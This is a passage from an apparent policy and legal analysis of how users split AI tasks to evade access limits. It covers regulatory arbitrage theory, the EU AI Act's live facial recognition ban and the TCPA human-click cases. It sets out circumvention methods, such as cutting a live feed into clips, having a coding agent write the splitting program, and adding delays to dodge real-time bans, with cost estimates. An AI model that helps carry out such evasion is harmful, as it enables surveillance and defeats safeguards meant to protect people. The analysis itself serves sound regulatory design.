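Kaplow's work gives a reason to hesitate before starting with a principle and writing the rule later. People go without the rule's guidance while the lawmaker waits, and waiting often teaches the lawmaker little. Courts often settle a question decades after it first arose with hardly more information than they had at the start. Kaplow would rather commission a study early, write the rule, and revise it when something changes, as legislatures do with tax codes. The better choice depends partly on how fast regulators can revise their rules. A regulator that can update a minimum delay every few months loses little by starting with a rule. If each amendment takes years, a principle may be safer.

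Schuett and colleagues write about duties on developers, and some of their assumptions apply better than others to limits on users. The assumption that risks change fast fits task splitting well, because users keep finding new methods. The assumption that the regulated party can cope with uncertainty fits users badly. A large developer can pay lawyers to interpret "safe and secure", but a wedding photographer sorting a folder of pictures is unlikely to pay for advice on what "unreasonably invades privacy" means. Many small users would either ignore such a limit or give up harmless uses to be safe. A regulator could therefore sensibly hold the AI company to a principle and require it to give its customers rules.

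### What splitting adds to the count

A new access limit may at first take skill to get round. Perhaps 20 people can write a program that cuts a live feed into clips, sends them off and reassembles the results, and each does it differently. Such rare and varied conduct suits a standard. At the invented prices used above, 20 cases would cost $40,000 under a standard and $202,000 under a rule.

Then one of the 20 publishes the program. Soon 5,000 people are running it, and because they all use the same software, they all do the same thing. Conduct that was rare and varied is now frequent and uniform, so by Kaplow's count a standard would cost about $5 million and a rule $700,000. It now makes sense to write a rule against the clip method, even if a standard was the right choice at first. Courts often do something similar. Kaplow describes precedent as the partial conversion of a standard into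 a rule, since a court that decides one case also tells people how it will decide similar ones.

These totals include the costs of writing and applying the law, but not the harm done by users who evade the rule by splitting tasks. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 customers in the table want the result that the limit is meant to prevent, and that each would do $20,000 of harm with it. If all 50 can evade the rule, they do $1 million of harm, which raises the rule's total cost from $300,000 to $1.3 million. The standard costs $1.02 million plus the harm done by anyone who escapes it, so it is cheaper overall only if it stops more than 36 of the 50. A standard that judges rarely enforce, or enforce after the harm is done, would cost more overall than the rule.

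The lawmaker can also repair the rule. If closing the gap takes another $200,000 of research and stops all 50 before they do any harm, the rule costs $500,000 in total and is cheaper than even a perfectly enforced standard. But users may find another gap. After three repairs the rule would still be cheaper, at $900,000. A fourth would bring it to $1.1 million and make the perfectly enforced standard the better choice. So the comparison depends on how common any one method of splitting is, how many workable methods there are, and how quickly people find them.

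A well-chosen rule can avoid this race. A rule against "consecutive clips of less than one minute" targets a method, so the program's author can evade it by changing a setting. A rule that holds every result for 24 hours applies whatever the method, so it doesn't need to be revised within that service, though it stops only purposes that require speed.

Splitting also makes it harder to say what counts as one case. Software can check each of a camera's 2,880 daily clips against a rule for almost nothing. Judging each clip separately under a standard, at $1,000 per clip, would cost $2.88 million a day, and the judge would learn little because half-minute clips of a station platform look much alike. Judging the whole day's clips together might cost $1,000 and would reveal the surveillance. When a task is split, a standard is therefore affordable only if the person applying it is allowed to treat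 the steps as one act and has a record of them all.

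## Regulatory arbitrage and the cost of splitting

A user who watches a station through 30-second clips has to find or write a program, pay for the uploads and put up with a delay. The argument that splitting defeats access limits holds only if the result is worth this money, effort and delay to the user. There is little direct evidence of how much money and effort AI users put into getting round limits. But companies have long rearranged their business to escape taxes and financial rules, and scholars, who call this *regulatory arbitrage*, have written a good deal about what makes it worthwhile and what stops it.

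### When a detour pays

The law professor Victor Fleischer, writing in the Texas Law Review in 2010, defined regulatory arbitrage as manipulating the structure of a deal to exploit a gap between its economic substance and its regulatory treatment. In one of his examples, small landowners in ancient Rome sold themselves into slavery because slaves paid no taxes, and kept farming the same land under a landlord's protection. The emperor Valens banned this in 368.

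In a modern example, foreigners who owned American shares owed a 30% tax on their dividends. Some investors instead signed a contract called a total-return swap, in which an investment bank paid them whatever the shares would have earned. These payments weren't dividends, so the tax didn't apply. But the bank charged a fee, the investor had to spend time understanding the contract, and the bank might fail to pay. The swap saved $3,000 in tax on $10,000 of dividends, so it made sense only if those costs came to less than $3,000.

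A swap also carries no shareholder vote, so it is useless to an investor who wants to change how the company is run. Fleischer therefore requires the two versions of a deal to be close substitutes strategically as well as economically. Clips are a close substitute for a live feed on a railway platform but not at a ticket gate.

An AI user gains from splitting a task when

value of the result > one-off cost + (number of steps × extra cost per step) + loss from getting a worse result.

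If everything on the right were zero, obeying the limit would be optional. In the early 1980s, the economist Joseph Stiglitz described four techniques that would similarly have made income tax optional if capital markets were perfectly efficient. Investors could have used them to avoid all tax on their investments, and even on their wages. Real markets aren't perfectly efficient, and Fleischer says that practical costs have stopped countless plans that worked in theory.

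### A gap that trading doesn't close

Ordinary financial arbitrage reduces its own profits. If the same thing sells for $1 in one market and $2 in another, traders buy it at the lower price and sell it at the higher one until the prices meet. One might expect the reward for splitting tasks to shrink too as more users discover it.

Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, argues that a price gap caused by regulation doesn't close when people exploit it. Suppose a bank owns a share priced at $100, and rules about the capital it must hold add 1%, for a total cost of $101. A derivative contract that earns the same but carries half the regulatory cost comes to $100.50. The 50-cent difference lasts as long as the rules differ, however many banks switch to the derivative, and only a political decision can remove it.

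By this reasoning, the thousandth user to split a task gains about as much as the first. The comparison is weaker for limits that an AI company sets itself, because a company that notices the clips can impose a minimum delay within days, while banks may use a gap in the law for years.

Partnoy cites research by Nicole Boyson, Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz, who found that banks constrained by capital rules engaged in more regulatory arbitrage than banks with capital to spare. If AI users behave like banks, the people who most want the forbidden result will be the most likely to go to the trouble of splitting the task. The limit can still be worth having, because stopping a thousand mildly curious shops from using face matching may prevent more surveillance than one determined stalker causes.

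Fleischer calls regulatory arbitrage "perfectly legal", but Partnoy objects that this obscures differences in what people believe about their own arrangements. Some are sure that theirs is lawful, while others are counting on regulators not to notice or not to sue. Partnoy thinks scholars should ask whether people reasonably believe they deserve the lighter treatment. A shopkeeper whose camera happens to save short files could reasonably believe this. Someone who wrote a program to turn clips back into a live feed would find it harder to justify that belief, and should also consider the risk of a closed account or a lawsuit when deciding whether to split the task.

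### What holds people back

Fleischer describes five constraints on regulatory arbitrage. The legal constraints are rules against avoidance, which may close a single known route or deny the benefit to a whole class of arrangements. Courts have developed tax doctrines that do the same. Fleischer considers narrow amendments dull but usually effective, though lawmakers can write them only once they know about the route.

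Transaction costs include the risk of trusting other people. American tax law doesn't let investors deduct a loss on shares that they buy back within 30 days. An investor can avoid this rule by selling the shares to a friend who sells them back at the same price on the thirty-first day. The promise is unwritten and no court would enforce it, so the plan works only for people with reliable friends. Five people who each film one neighbourhood for a shared surveillance project must also trust each other without an enforceable agreement. Complexity is another transaction cost. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, had more than 3,000 arrangements that kept debts off its balance sheet, and its own executives no longer understood its overall finances.

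The professional constraint is a law firm's wish to protect its reputation, and the ethical one is a lawyer's conscience. Fleischer thinks both have become "almost trivial". Clients can shop around for a favourable opinion, and lawyers believe they should set out every lawful option and let the client choose. Clients, in turn, feel obliged to save money for their shareholders.

Political constraints matter more. An executive may drop a lawful scheme because it would look bad to customers or provoke new legislation. Fleischer notes that politically connected companies can manage this risk better.

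Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, asks why there isn't more regulatory arbitrage, given that gaps between laws are everywhere and technology companies are unusually good at exploiting them. Part of the answer is that a business needs "social license", meaning the public's acceptance. Uber kept its fares low partly by treating its drivers as independent contractors rather than employees. In 2017, after a series of scandals, London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence, citing Greyball, software the company had used elsewhere to evade regulators. Uber won a short licence on appeal in 2018, after agreeing to new leadership in London and an independent board to oversee its British operations. Pollman points out that this kind of pressure works only if people can see what the company is doing.

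Laws and resources also come bundled together. Facebook used to manage 1.5 billion users' data from Ireland, where corporate taxes were low. When a strict European privacy law was about to take effect, it moved management of that data to its American headquarters, because keeping it in Ireland would have meant accepting the new law. An AI user who splits a task across suppliers faces similar bundles, since the supplier that accepts live video may have the less accurate model.

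Some companies would also rather change a law than work around it. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage*, Pollman gives the example of Bird, an electric scooter company that operated even in cities without favourable laws. When some cities pushed back, it used lobbying and its riders' support to win new rules. Unlike a stalker, a large AI customer can do something similar by asking the provider for an exception, which may be cheaper than building a system to split tasks.

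### Three ways round the EU AI Act

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, apply the same thinking to the EU AI Act. They use the word *avoision* for conduct that falls between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, obeying the letter of a law but defeating its intent. Companies have a motive, since some estimates put the cost of making an AI system comply with the Act as high as €400,000. Their taxonomy has three tiers, ordered by how much of the law still applies to the company.

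| Tier | What the company tries to do | A predicted example under the Act | A precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Escape the law altogether | Run an AI system abroad, pass its output through ordinary software, and send only the final result to the EU | Seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals, which EU rules on genetic modification did not cover |
| Exemptions | Qualify for an exception | Present commercial work as scientific research | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for research |
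| Categories | Fall into a class with lighter duties | Use a large model to train a smaller one that stays below the Act's threshold for computing power | Chrysler made a car that counted as a truck |

In their scope example, Yew and colleagues imagine a company that splits the task of labelling videos. AI models outside the EU tag a video's speech, sounds and pictures. A simple rule-based program, also outside the EU, merges the tags into one label, and European users search by that label. The Act covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, but the company could argue that the label is the output of ordinary software. Yew and colleagues also predict that companies will add a human reviewer to escape the Act's definition of an AI system.

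In their account, Chrysler designed a 2001 vehicle so that the distance between its wheels made it a "light truck", because passenger cars faced stricter environmental rules. But light trucks were subject to an import tax, so Chrysler imported the vehicles as passenger cars, then tore out the rear seats and seatbelts to make them count as light trucks again. (Ford is better known for removing seats this way, from its vans.) This makes sense only if the discarded seats cost less than the tax.

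Most of the taxonomy's predictions rest on analogies of this kind. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they found little documented avoision of the Act, which was still new, and that courts might rule out some of the strategies. The precedents are good evidence that companies will pay for wasteful workarounds when the saving is large enough, but weaker evidence on whether the AI versions would work or what they would cost. They also involve companies escaping legal duties, and a private person evading an AI provider's limits may be in a very different position.

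### The lone user, the company and the state

Fleischer studied well-advised companies, so applying the five constraints to anyone else involves some guesswork. Most of them hardly exist for a lone AI user. A stalker at home has no law firm with a reputation to protect, no shareholders who might worry about complexity, and no public watching. Legal constraints apply only if somebody notices. The user is limited mostly by their own time and skill.

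Conscience may be a stronger restraint here than Fleischer's account suggests. In a company, lawyers defer to clients and clients defer to shareholders, so nobody feels responsible for the decision, but a person acting alone has nobody to defer to. Conscience might therefore stop someone who is only tempted, though probably not someone who has already decided to follow a former partner.

A company has more money and expertise, but it is easier to constrain. It can lose contracts, and regulators can fine it. Splitting a task across departments creates records and involves employees, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist. A business that sells to the public also has to worry about losing public acceptance, as Uber found. A little-known firm that sells surveillance tools to other businesses has less to fear from its customers, who may have bought the tools for surveillance.

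States vary the most. A government agency can afford almost any transaction cost, and its legislature may be able to change a law that stands in the way. Its own courts and lawyers can still restrain it if they are independent. Political constraints may be strong if voters find out, but an intelligence agency works in secret, so Pollman's point about visibility applies in reverse. A state also has less need to split tasks if it can build its own system or persuade a supplier to drop the limit.

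### The price of a click

Lawmakers can design a rule to make avoidance harder. In the 1970s and early 1980s, many wealthy Americans invested in ventures such as alpaca farms that produced paper losses, which they deducted from their other income. Congress then restricted these deductions for people who took no active part in the business. Fleischer explains that this worked because a busy doctor or lawyer doesn't have ten spare hours a month to work on an alpaca farm.

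A limit that requires a human click before each action also charges the user in human time. Suppose each click takes five seconds and the person clicking earns $20 an hour. Then

5 seconds × ($20 ÷ 3,600 seconds) = about 2.8 cents per action.

A thousand actions cost about $28 and take 83 minutes. Ten million cost about $278,000 and take almost 13,900 hours.

The click therefore stops any use that would earn less than 2.8 cents per action. An advertiser who makes $50 from one in 10,000 recipients of unwanted messages would earn half a cent per message and give up. A fraudster who steals $1,000 from one recipient in 10,000 would earn ten cents per message and continue. A stalker who needs a thousand searches to find someone pays $28. A government that wants to check ten million citizens once each pays $278,000, a small sum in most national budgets.

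So the limit works against bulk uses with a low value per action, whether or not they do much harm. It hardly affects small-scale, high-value uses, including some of the most harmful ones.

The price also depends on who is allowed to click. If users can hire people at $2 an hour, ten million clicks would cost only about $28,000. The rule for alpaca farms was stricter and required investors to take part themselves. If an AI provider likewise accepted clicks only from the account holder, that person could approve 5,760 actions in an eight-hour day, and ten million would take nearly seven years.

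### Does cheaper AI make splitting cheaper?

Technology has reduced the drawbacks of splitting before. Pollman describes how Napster, an early service for sharing music, ran into legal trouble because it controlled a central system. Its successor Gnutella spread the same work across users' own computers, so nobody owned or controlled the network. This protected it from liability but made it unstable, and it performed poorly. The next generation of software, such as Kazaa, brought back just enough hierarchy to work well without the central control that had doomed Napster. The instability and poor performance that Gnutella's users had accepted as a consequence of dividing the system turned out to be mostly an engineering problem.

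AI can now do much of this engineering. A coding agent can write the program that cuts up a feed, uploads the clips and combines the matches, and the price of such work has been falling fast. The table shows how this might change the cost of watching one camera for a day, which takes 2,880 clips. The prices are invented and exclude the face-matching service's charges. Without AI, a programmer works for two days at $400 a day, and a clerk then spends one minute on each clip at $20 an hour. With AI, an agent writes the program for $10, and combining the results costs a tenth of a cent per clip.

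| | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Write the program (once) | $800 | $10 |
| Combine the results | $960 | $2.88 |
| Click to approve each clip, if the provider requires it | $80 | $80 |
| **Total for the first day** | **$1,840** | **$92.88** |

Without the click, AI would cut the cost from $1,760 to about $13. Many people who would never spend $1,760 to watch a platform might spend $13. AI also lets one person do work that used to need accomplices, so that person no longer has to trust a friend or worry that a contractor will report the plan. This removes one of the transaction costs that Fleischer describes, though a model may refuse a step that looks suspicious.

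Cheaper AI does not shorten a provider's 24-hour hold on a result or lower the cost of an hour of a clerk's time. In the table, clicking accounts for about 4% of the cost when the task is split by hand and 86% when it is split with AI. A limit that demands human time therefore costs as much to meet as before, while the other obstacles to splitting get cheaper to overcome. But it also gives the user a strong reason to let software do the clicking.

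## Live video but not recordings: facial recognition in the EU

The EU AI Act draws a line for police similar to that of the imaginary video service that refuses live feeds but accepts 30-second clips. Article 5 bans most live facial recognition by police in public places, but police may still search recorded video under lighter conditions. The legislators wrote the Act to prevent police from escaping the ban by adding a short delay. It is less clear how long a delay has to be before the ban stops applying.

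### What the ban covers

The Act uses the term *remote biometric identification* for systems that identify people by comparing their faces, voices, gait or other features with those in a database, typically from a distance and without their active involvement. The term doesn't cover an airport passport gate that only checks that a traveller matches the photograph in their own passport.

The ban in Article 5(1)(h) applies only when somebody uses a "real-time" system in a publicly accessible space for law enforcement. Real-time systems identify people without a significant delay. The ban doesn't cover "post" systems, which search stored material.

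The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain each condition with examples. Because the ban covers only use, a company may sell a real-time system, and a city's police may install cameras capable of live face matching, even outside bars and places of worship. The police break the ban when they use the cameras to identify passers-by indiscriminately.

A concert hall is publicly accessible even if visitors need a ticket, but a prison, a border checkpoint and an office that requires a badge are not. So the ban doesn't apply at a border checkpoint, but it normally does on the street leading to it.

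The law enforcement condition leaves out most private users. The ban does not stop a hotel from recognising its VIP guests, or a shopping mall from looking for shoplifters on its own behalf, but data protection law may. It prevented a Dutch supermarket from using live facial recognition against shoplifters, and a French court rejected a trial of facial recognition at two schools because badges would have been less intrusive.

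### Three exceptions, if national law allows them

Police may use live identification where it is strictly necessary for one of three aims:

- to find particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or to find missing people
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to locate or identify a person suspected of one of 16 listed types of serious crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

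Burglary is not on the list, so in one of the Commission's examples police may not use live facial recognition to look for a man who has burgled several homes, even though they have a composite picture of him and would limit the search to particular streets and a single weekend. Police also may not scan everyone who enters a festival in the hope of finding wanted criminals, though they might be able to search for one wanted drug trafficker whom they have reason to expect there.

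Each exception applies only in countries that have passed a law allowing it. Police there also need authorisation for each use. In an emergency they may start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. Even with authorisation, they may not arrest someone solely because the system found a match.

Countries can choose different exceptions, crimes and authorising bodies, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. They also define crimes differently. Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas note on Verfassungsblog that Germany has a special code for international crimes such as those tried by the International Criminal Court, while Italy has not written them into its criminal law. A live search for a war crimes suspect could therefore be lawful in Germany but not in Italy, even if both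 countries adopted the same exception.

### Lighter duties for recordings, and a later start

The Act classes searches of recordings as *high-risk*, which means that it allows them under conditions. The table compares the main conditions for police.

| | Live identification | Searches of recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Banned, with three exceptions | Allowed, with duties |
| When police must ask for authorisation | Before each use, or within 24 hours in an emergency | Before use or within 48 hours, even without an emergency |
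| Uses that need no authorisation | None | Identifying a potential suspect for the first time |
| Start date | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027, or as late as 2 August 2030 for older systems |

The Commission's guidelines give August 2026 as the start date for the duties on identification from recordings, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since postponed them. It did not change the start date of the ban on live identification.

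Many police forces will have even longer to comply. If a model of face-matching system is on the market before December 2027 and its design doesn't change significantly, public authorities have until August 2030. The extension covers every unit of that model, so a force that buys one in 2029 also has until August 2030.

For now, police can search recordings without the authorisation that the Act will eventually require. They must still follow an EU directive on police data, which allows them to identify people biometrically only when it is strictly necessary and national law authorises it. France, for example, has a criminal records database, set up by a 2012 decree, that the Commission mentions in connection with such searches. Other countries may have no adequate legal basis. According to Giannini and Tas, many countries, including Italy and the Netherlands, had by late 2024 just copied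 the directive's general wording into national law. The board of European data protection authorities considers that wording too imprecise to justify processing biometric data.

The police have faced little enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum found that, before the AI Act, data protection authorities had taken action over biometric identification only against private companies, notably Clearview AI, which sells face searches to the police. Fines for breaking the AI Act's ban on live identification became possible in August 2025.

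### How long is a significant delay?

A police force could try the same method as the user with the clips, recording for 30 seconds and only then matching the faces. Recital 17, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, leaves "no scope for circumventing the rules" on real-time use by adding minor delays. (A recital explains the reasons for a law and helps courts interpret it.) The Act's definition of a real-time system also covers systems with limited short delays, to prevent the same evasion.

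Neither passage gives a number of minutes. The Commission says that whether a delay is significant must be assessed case by case, but its rule of thumb is that a delay is significant "at least" once the person has probably left the place where the camera filmed them. A system that screens visitors as they enter a concert is real-time. If police film the visitors and search the footage after the concert to identify someone involved in an incident, the identification is "post".

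In another of the Commission's examples, a police officer secretly photographs someone with a phone and sends the picture to a database for an immediate search. Depending on the circumstances, the ban may apply even though the officer used a still image rather than video. So the file format doesn't determine whether the ban applies, and police could not avoid it by cutting a live feed into clips.

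The table applies the Act and the rule of thumb to three delays in three places.

| Delay | Ticket gate | Platform where people wait four minutes | Three-hour concert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | Probably real-time | Real-time | Real-time |
| One hour | Post | Post | Unclear while the concert lasts |
| One day | Post | Post | Post |

Whether the 45-second delay at the ticket gate is significant depends on what "the place" means. If it means the few square metres that the camera can see, the passenger has left long before the delay ends, so the delay is significant. But under that reading, a one-minute delay on any busy pavement would get around the ban, which Recital 17 is meant to prevent. If the place is the whole station, the passenger is probably still there and the delay is minor. That reading fits the recital better, though the Commission does not define "place".

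The concert is harder to classify because the text supports either answer. Suppose police film everyone who comes in at eight o'clock. A fight breaks out at nine, and they search the footage while the audience is still inside. The Commission's rule of thumb suggests this is real-time use, since officers could walk in and arrest the person they identify. But Recital 17 describes post systems as using material recorded before the system is used on the people in it, and this footage was already an hour old when police decided to search it.

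A day is almost always a significant delay. The rule of thumb is less helpful at a protest camp, where people the police filmed on Monday may still be there on Tuesday. But the Commission's words "at least" mean that a delay can be significant even if the person hasn't left, so police could argue that 24 hours is long enough anywhere. They would probably be right, even though they could use the result to arrest someone still in the camp.

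A delay of a few minutes is the most useful to a police force that wants to test the limits of the ban. If a network of street cameras holds back every match for five minutes, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second will have walked 420 metres from each spot before the police learn they were there. Each match, considered on its own, could count as "post" rather than real-time identification. Yet the police can still follow the person's route across the city and send a car ahead to meet them. The Commission describes tracking people's movements as a capability of real-time systems, and a court that considered the matches together would have good reason to apply the ban.

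The Commission can't settle these cases itself. It acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended banned assemblies. Civil liberties groups argued that this use would break the AI Act. Whether it would depended largely on how quickly the police worked. Matching marchers' faces while they were still in the street would probably be real-time identification, but matching them a week later would not.

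The Act therefore deals fairly well with tasks split by a short delay. Police who want to stop someone on the spot need the result while the person is nearby, so speed is almost essential to that purpose. If they only want to know who was there, they can wait until the ban no longer applies.

### Why draw the line at live video?

The main argument for treating live video differently from recordings is that live identification takes effect at once and leaves little time to correct a mistake, as the legislators say in Recital 32. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, repeats this reasoning in *Prohibited practices*, along with the concern that inaccurate systems can discriminate by age, ethnicity, gender or disability.

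Police have less time to check a match from live video than one from a recording. Suppose, for illustration, that 50,000 people pass a station's cameras in a day and the system wrongly matches one in 10,000 of them with someone on a watch list, producing five false alarms. With live video, officers may stop each of these innocent people within a minute or two of the match. If the same matches come from a recording, a detective can compare the pictures carefully and find out where each person was that day before police approach anyone.

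This argument depends on detectives using the extra time to check a match, which the delay doesn't force them to do. The Act will normally require two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but that duty is among those postponed to December 2027.

On Verfassungsblog, Giannini and Tas argue against the distinction between live and recorded video. They report that academics and campaign groups see a similar risk of persistent tracking in both, and they suggest that searching recordings could be more intrusive. Police can draw on far more footage than a live camera provides and take as long as they like to analyse it. Someone who fears being identified months after a demonstration may decide not to go, even if the cameras don't match faces live.

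One of the Commission's examples supports them. In an imaginary EU country, organisers of street protests must notify the authorities three days in advance or risk six months in prison and a fine of 8,000 euros. To identify an organiser who gave no notice, police compare recorded video from street cameras with photographs on social media. The AI Act does not prohibit this. It would prohibit a live search for the same person, because the offence is not on the list of serious crimes and the maximum sentence is too short.

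The example draws on *Glukhin v Russia*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2023. The court held that Russian police had acted disproportionately in using facial recognition against a protester, both on recordings and live, because there was no risk to public order or transport safety. The Commission therefore doubts whether the search in its example would be strictly necessary. So human rights law may protect the organiser where the AI Act doesn't. Judges applying human rights law ask why the police wanted the person's name and whether that reason justified the search, and they can ask this however long after filming the search took place.

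The line was also a political compromise. The European Parliament supported a full ban on live biometric surveillance in June 2023, but negotiations that December led to the present exceptions, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*. Parliament's text would also have banned most searches of recordings, allowing them only when police were prosecuting serious crimes and had a court's permission.

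The risk of hasty mistakes supports strict controls on live identification, but it does little to justify the much looser controls on recordings. A correct match from last month's footage can reveal a person's movements, friends and politics just as well as a live match.

### Dividing the work between tools and agencies

Police can also try to divide a live search among several tools. The Commission imagines a system that screens the emotions of football fans, detects possible aggression and then starts live identification in that part of the stadium to find known hooligans. The Act does not ban the emotion screening, since the fans are neither at work nor at school, but this doesn't make the live identification lawful.

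Dividing a search among organisations can be harder to detect. American police have done this with searches of photographs. San Francisco barred its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and Austin, Texas, did the same in 2020. In May 2024, The Washington Post reported that officers in both cities had asked other police agencies to run searches for them. San Francisco's police had done so at least five times, without a match. Austin's police had received results from at least 13 searches run by police in neighbouring Leander, and some appeared to have produced matches.

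The Leander officers were allowed to use the software. But San Francisco's ordinance bars city departments from using information obtained through facial recognition as well as the technology itself, and a police spokesman told the Post that the requests had violated it. Because the ordinance covered the results, the San Francisco officers still broke the rules when they split the task, and they had to rely on nobody noticing. The department faced no consequences from the city.

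The ban on live identification applies to every law enforcement authority in the EU, so one police force could not avoid it by asking another for help. It also applies to private organisations acting on behalf of the police. If a shopping mall uses live facial recognition to find shoplifters at the request and under the direction of the police, its use is illegal. A charity that searches for missing children on its own initiative is outside the ban, but the police need authorisation if they instruct and supervise the search.

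The difficulty is deciding what counts as acting on the police's behalf. The Commission says that the police must instruct the other organisation "on all major aspects" and supervise it. Suppose a detective gives a mall's security manager a photograph of a man and asks for a call if he turns up. The mall already scans its visitors for its own reasons, and the detective gives no further instructions. On the Commission's account, this might not be law enforcement, even though the police would learn where the man was within seconds. Data protection law might well forbid the mall's scanning, but a search that the police closely supervised would still face a stricter ban than one they casually requested.

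## A human click before every action: limits on automation

The EU's ban on live facial recognition restricts how quickly police get a result. Other access limits restrict automation by requiring a person to start each action, though software may do most of the work. American law has had a similar limit since 1991, when Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA). Companies that wanted to make thousands of calls a day had a strong reason to find out how little a person could do without breaking the law.

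### What Congress restricted

The TCPA forbids calling a mobile phone with an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialler, unless the person called has consented. It defines an autodialler as equipment with the capacity to store or produce telephone numbers, "using a random or sequential number generator", and to dial them. A separate ban covers artificial and prerecorded voices.

Congress wanted to protect people's privacy from unsolicited calls, but the autodialler ban is an access limit. It applies to charities as well as swindlers, and does not apply to anyone who dials by hand.

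Courts disagreed for years about what the definition covers. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that federal courts in the western states follow, read the definition to include any equipment that could store a list of numbers and dial them automatically. A debt collector in those states therefore needed debtors' consent before using a machine to dial a list of their mobile numbers.

### One click, one call

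LiveVox, a company that runs calling software on its own servers, offered its clients four dialling systems on one platform. One was fully automated. Another, called Human Call Initiator (HCI), worked like this:

1. The client uploads a file of telephone numbers and presses "play".
2. The platform shows the numbers to a *clicker agent*, a worker whose job is to start calls.
3. The clicker agent clicks on one number, and the system dials it.
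4. Software detects whether a person or an answering machine has picked up.
5. If it is a person, the software passes the call to a *closer agent*, who does the talking.

When no closer agent is free, the clicker agent's screen shows no numbers. The automated system did much the same job without the clicker agent. LiveVox had in effect given a person one step of an autodialler's work.

Allied Interstate, a debt collector, made at least 10,000 calls a day with HCI. In spring 2018 it called one number about 77 times in a month, looking for a Mr Chapman who owed money to a storage company. Richard Meier said the phone was his and sued without a lawyer. In *Richard Meier v. Allied Interstate, LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California ruled for Allied in February 2020.

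The court reasoned that every machine needs a person at some point, if only to switch it on, so it focused on whether a person acts at the moment of dialling. Pressing "play" on the automated system starts a campaign that then runs by itself, whereas HCI's clicker agents had to click for every call. The court accepted that a single click might seem too small to count, but thought the clicks were substantial taken together. It cited eight earlier decisions about HCI that had reached the same result.

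Adding up the clicks made the human contribution look larger. The court had no reason to add up the calls, because the autodialler ban doesn't depend on their number.

### Why the whole platform did not count

Meier also argued that the relevant equipment was the whole platform, which included an automated dialler that Allied could use. All four systems shared a database of numbers and the software that routed calls to agents. To switch a campaign from HCI to automated dialling, a client stopped it, requeued it, picked the other dialler from a menu, requeued it again and pressed "play". The client didn't have to upload the numbers again.

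The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, had given this argument some support. In 2015 it considered a case in which two companies split the task of sending text messages. One owned the equipment that stored the numbers, and the other owned the equipment that sent the texts. The FCC said that companies could not avoid the TCPA by dividing ownership in this way, and that what mattered was the "net result" of combining the equipment. In 2018 an appeals court struck down the FCC's wider definition of an autodialler, partly because it seemed to cover every smartphone, but the district court still found the reasoning about combined equipment useful.

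The court then applied that reasoning only to the components Allied had used for these calls, which together could not dial without a person. HCI and the automated dialler had separate queues and ran on separate servers. A client could easily switch between them, but the statutory test depends on what the equipment can do, not what its user can do. The court also worried that a broader view would cover any dialler that shared a database with an automated one, and said that Congress had not meant to punish companies that take care to comply.

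Whether Allied complied with the Act or avoided it depends on what Congress objected to. If Congress objected to machines dialling people, LiveVox built a system that did what the law required. If it objected to the number of unwanted calls, HCI let a debt collector keep making them. The Act's wording supports the first interpretation, but its stated aim supports the second.

The judge in this case saw every step, and the vendor's own executive explained how they fitted together, but the calls were still lawful. Better monitoring would therefore not have changed the outcome, unlike in the usual argument about splitting tasks, where the user succeeds because nobody connects the steps in time.

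The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the decision in *Richard Meier v. Allied Interstate LLC* (2022), an opinion that does not bind later courts. The court noted that changing diallers took at least five steps and was more than flipping a switch. This is good evidence that the two diallers were separate products, but weaker evidence of a practical obstacle, since a client would take those steps once and then save 10,000 clicks a day.

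### A different test

By then the question had become whether an autodialler must use a random or sequential number generator. In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Noah Duguid, who had never opened a Facebook account but could not stop text messages warning him about logins to one. The Court ruled unanimously for Facebook, holding that equipment counts as an autodialler only if it can use such a generator to store or produce numbers. Otherwise, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in a passage that Courthouse News quotes, the definition "would capture virtually all modern cell phones".

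The table shows what this did to the law in the western states.

| How the caller works | Autodialler before 2021? | Autodialler after *Duguid*? |
|---|---|---|
| Software dials randomly generated numbers | Yes | Yes |
| Software dials a list of known numbers | Yes | No, according to most courts |
| A clicker agent starts each call from a list | No | No |
| A clicker agent starts each call to a randomly generated number | No | Disputed |

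The second row matters most. The autodialler ban no longer stops a debt collector from having software dial a list of debtors without clicker agents. The ban still restricts a technology that Shanor calls obsolescent in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*. Meier argued that LiveVox was a "sequential number generator" because it dialled uploaded numbers in order. The Ninth Circuit replied that this would turn almost any system that stores and dials a list into an autodialler, which the Supreme Court had just refused to do.

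Lawyers disagreed about whether the click still had any legal value. Troutman (2021), in *Months after TCPA ruling, footnote leaves long, troublesome tail*, argued that a footnote in *Duguid* had undermined the human intervention test, formerly the "bedrock" of this area of law. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Human Intervention Still Answers the Call* (2021) reported a case in which the test still helped a company that sent text messages.

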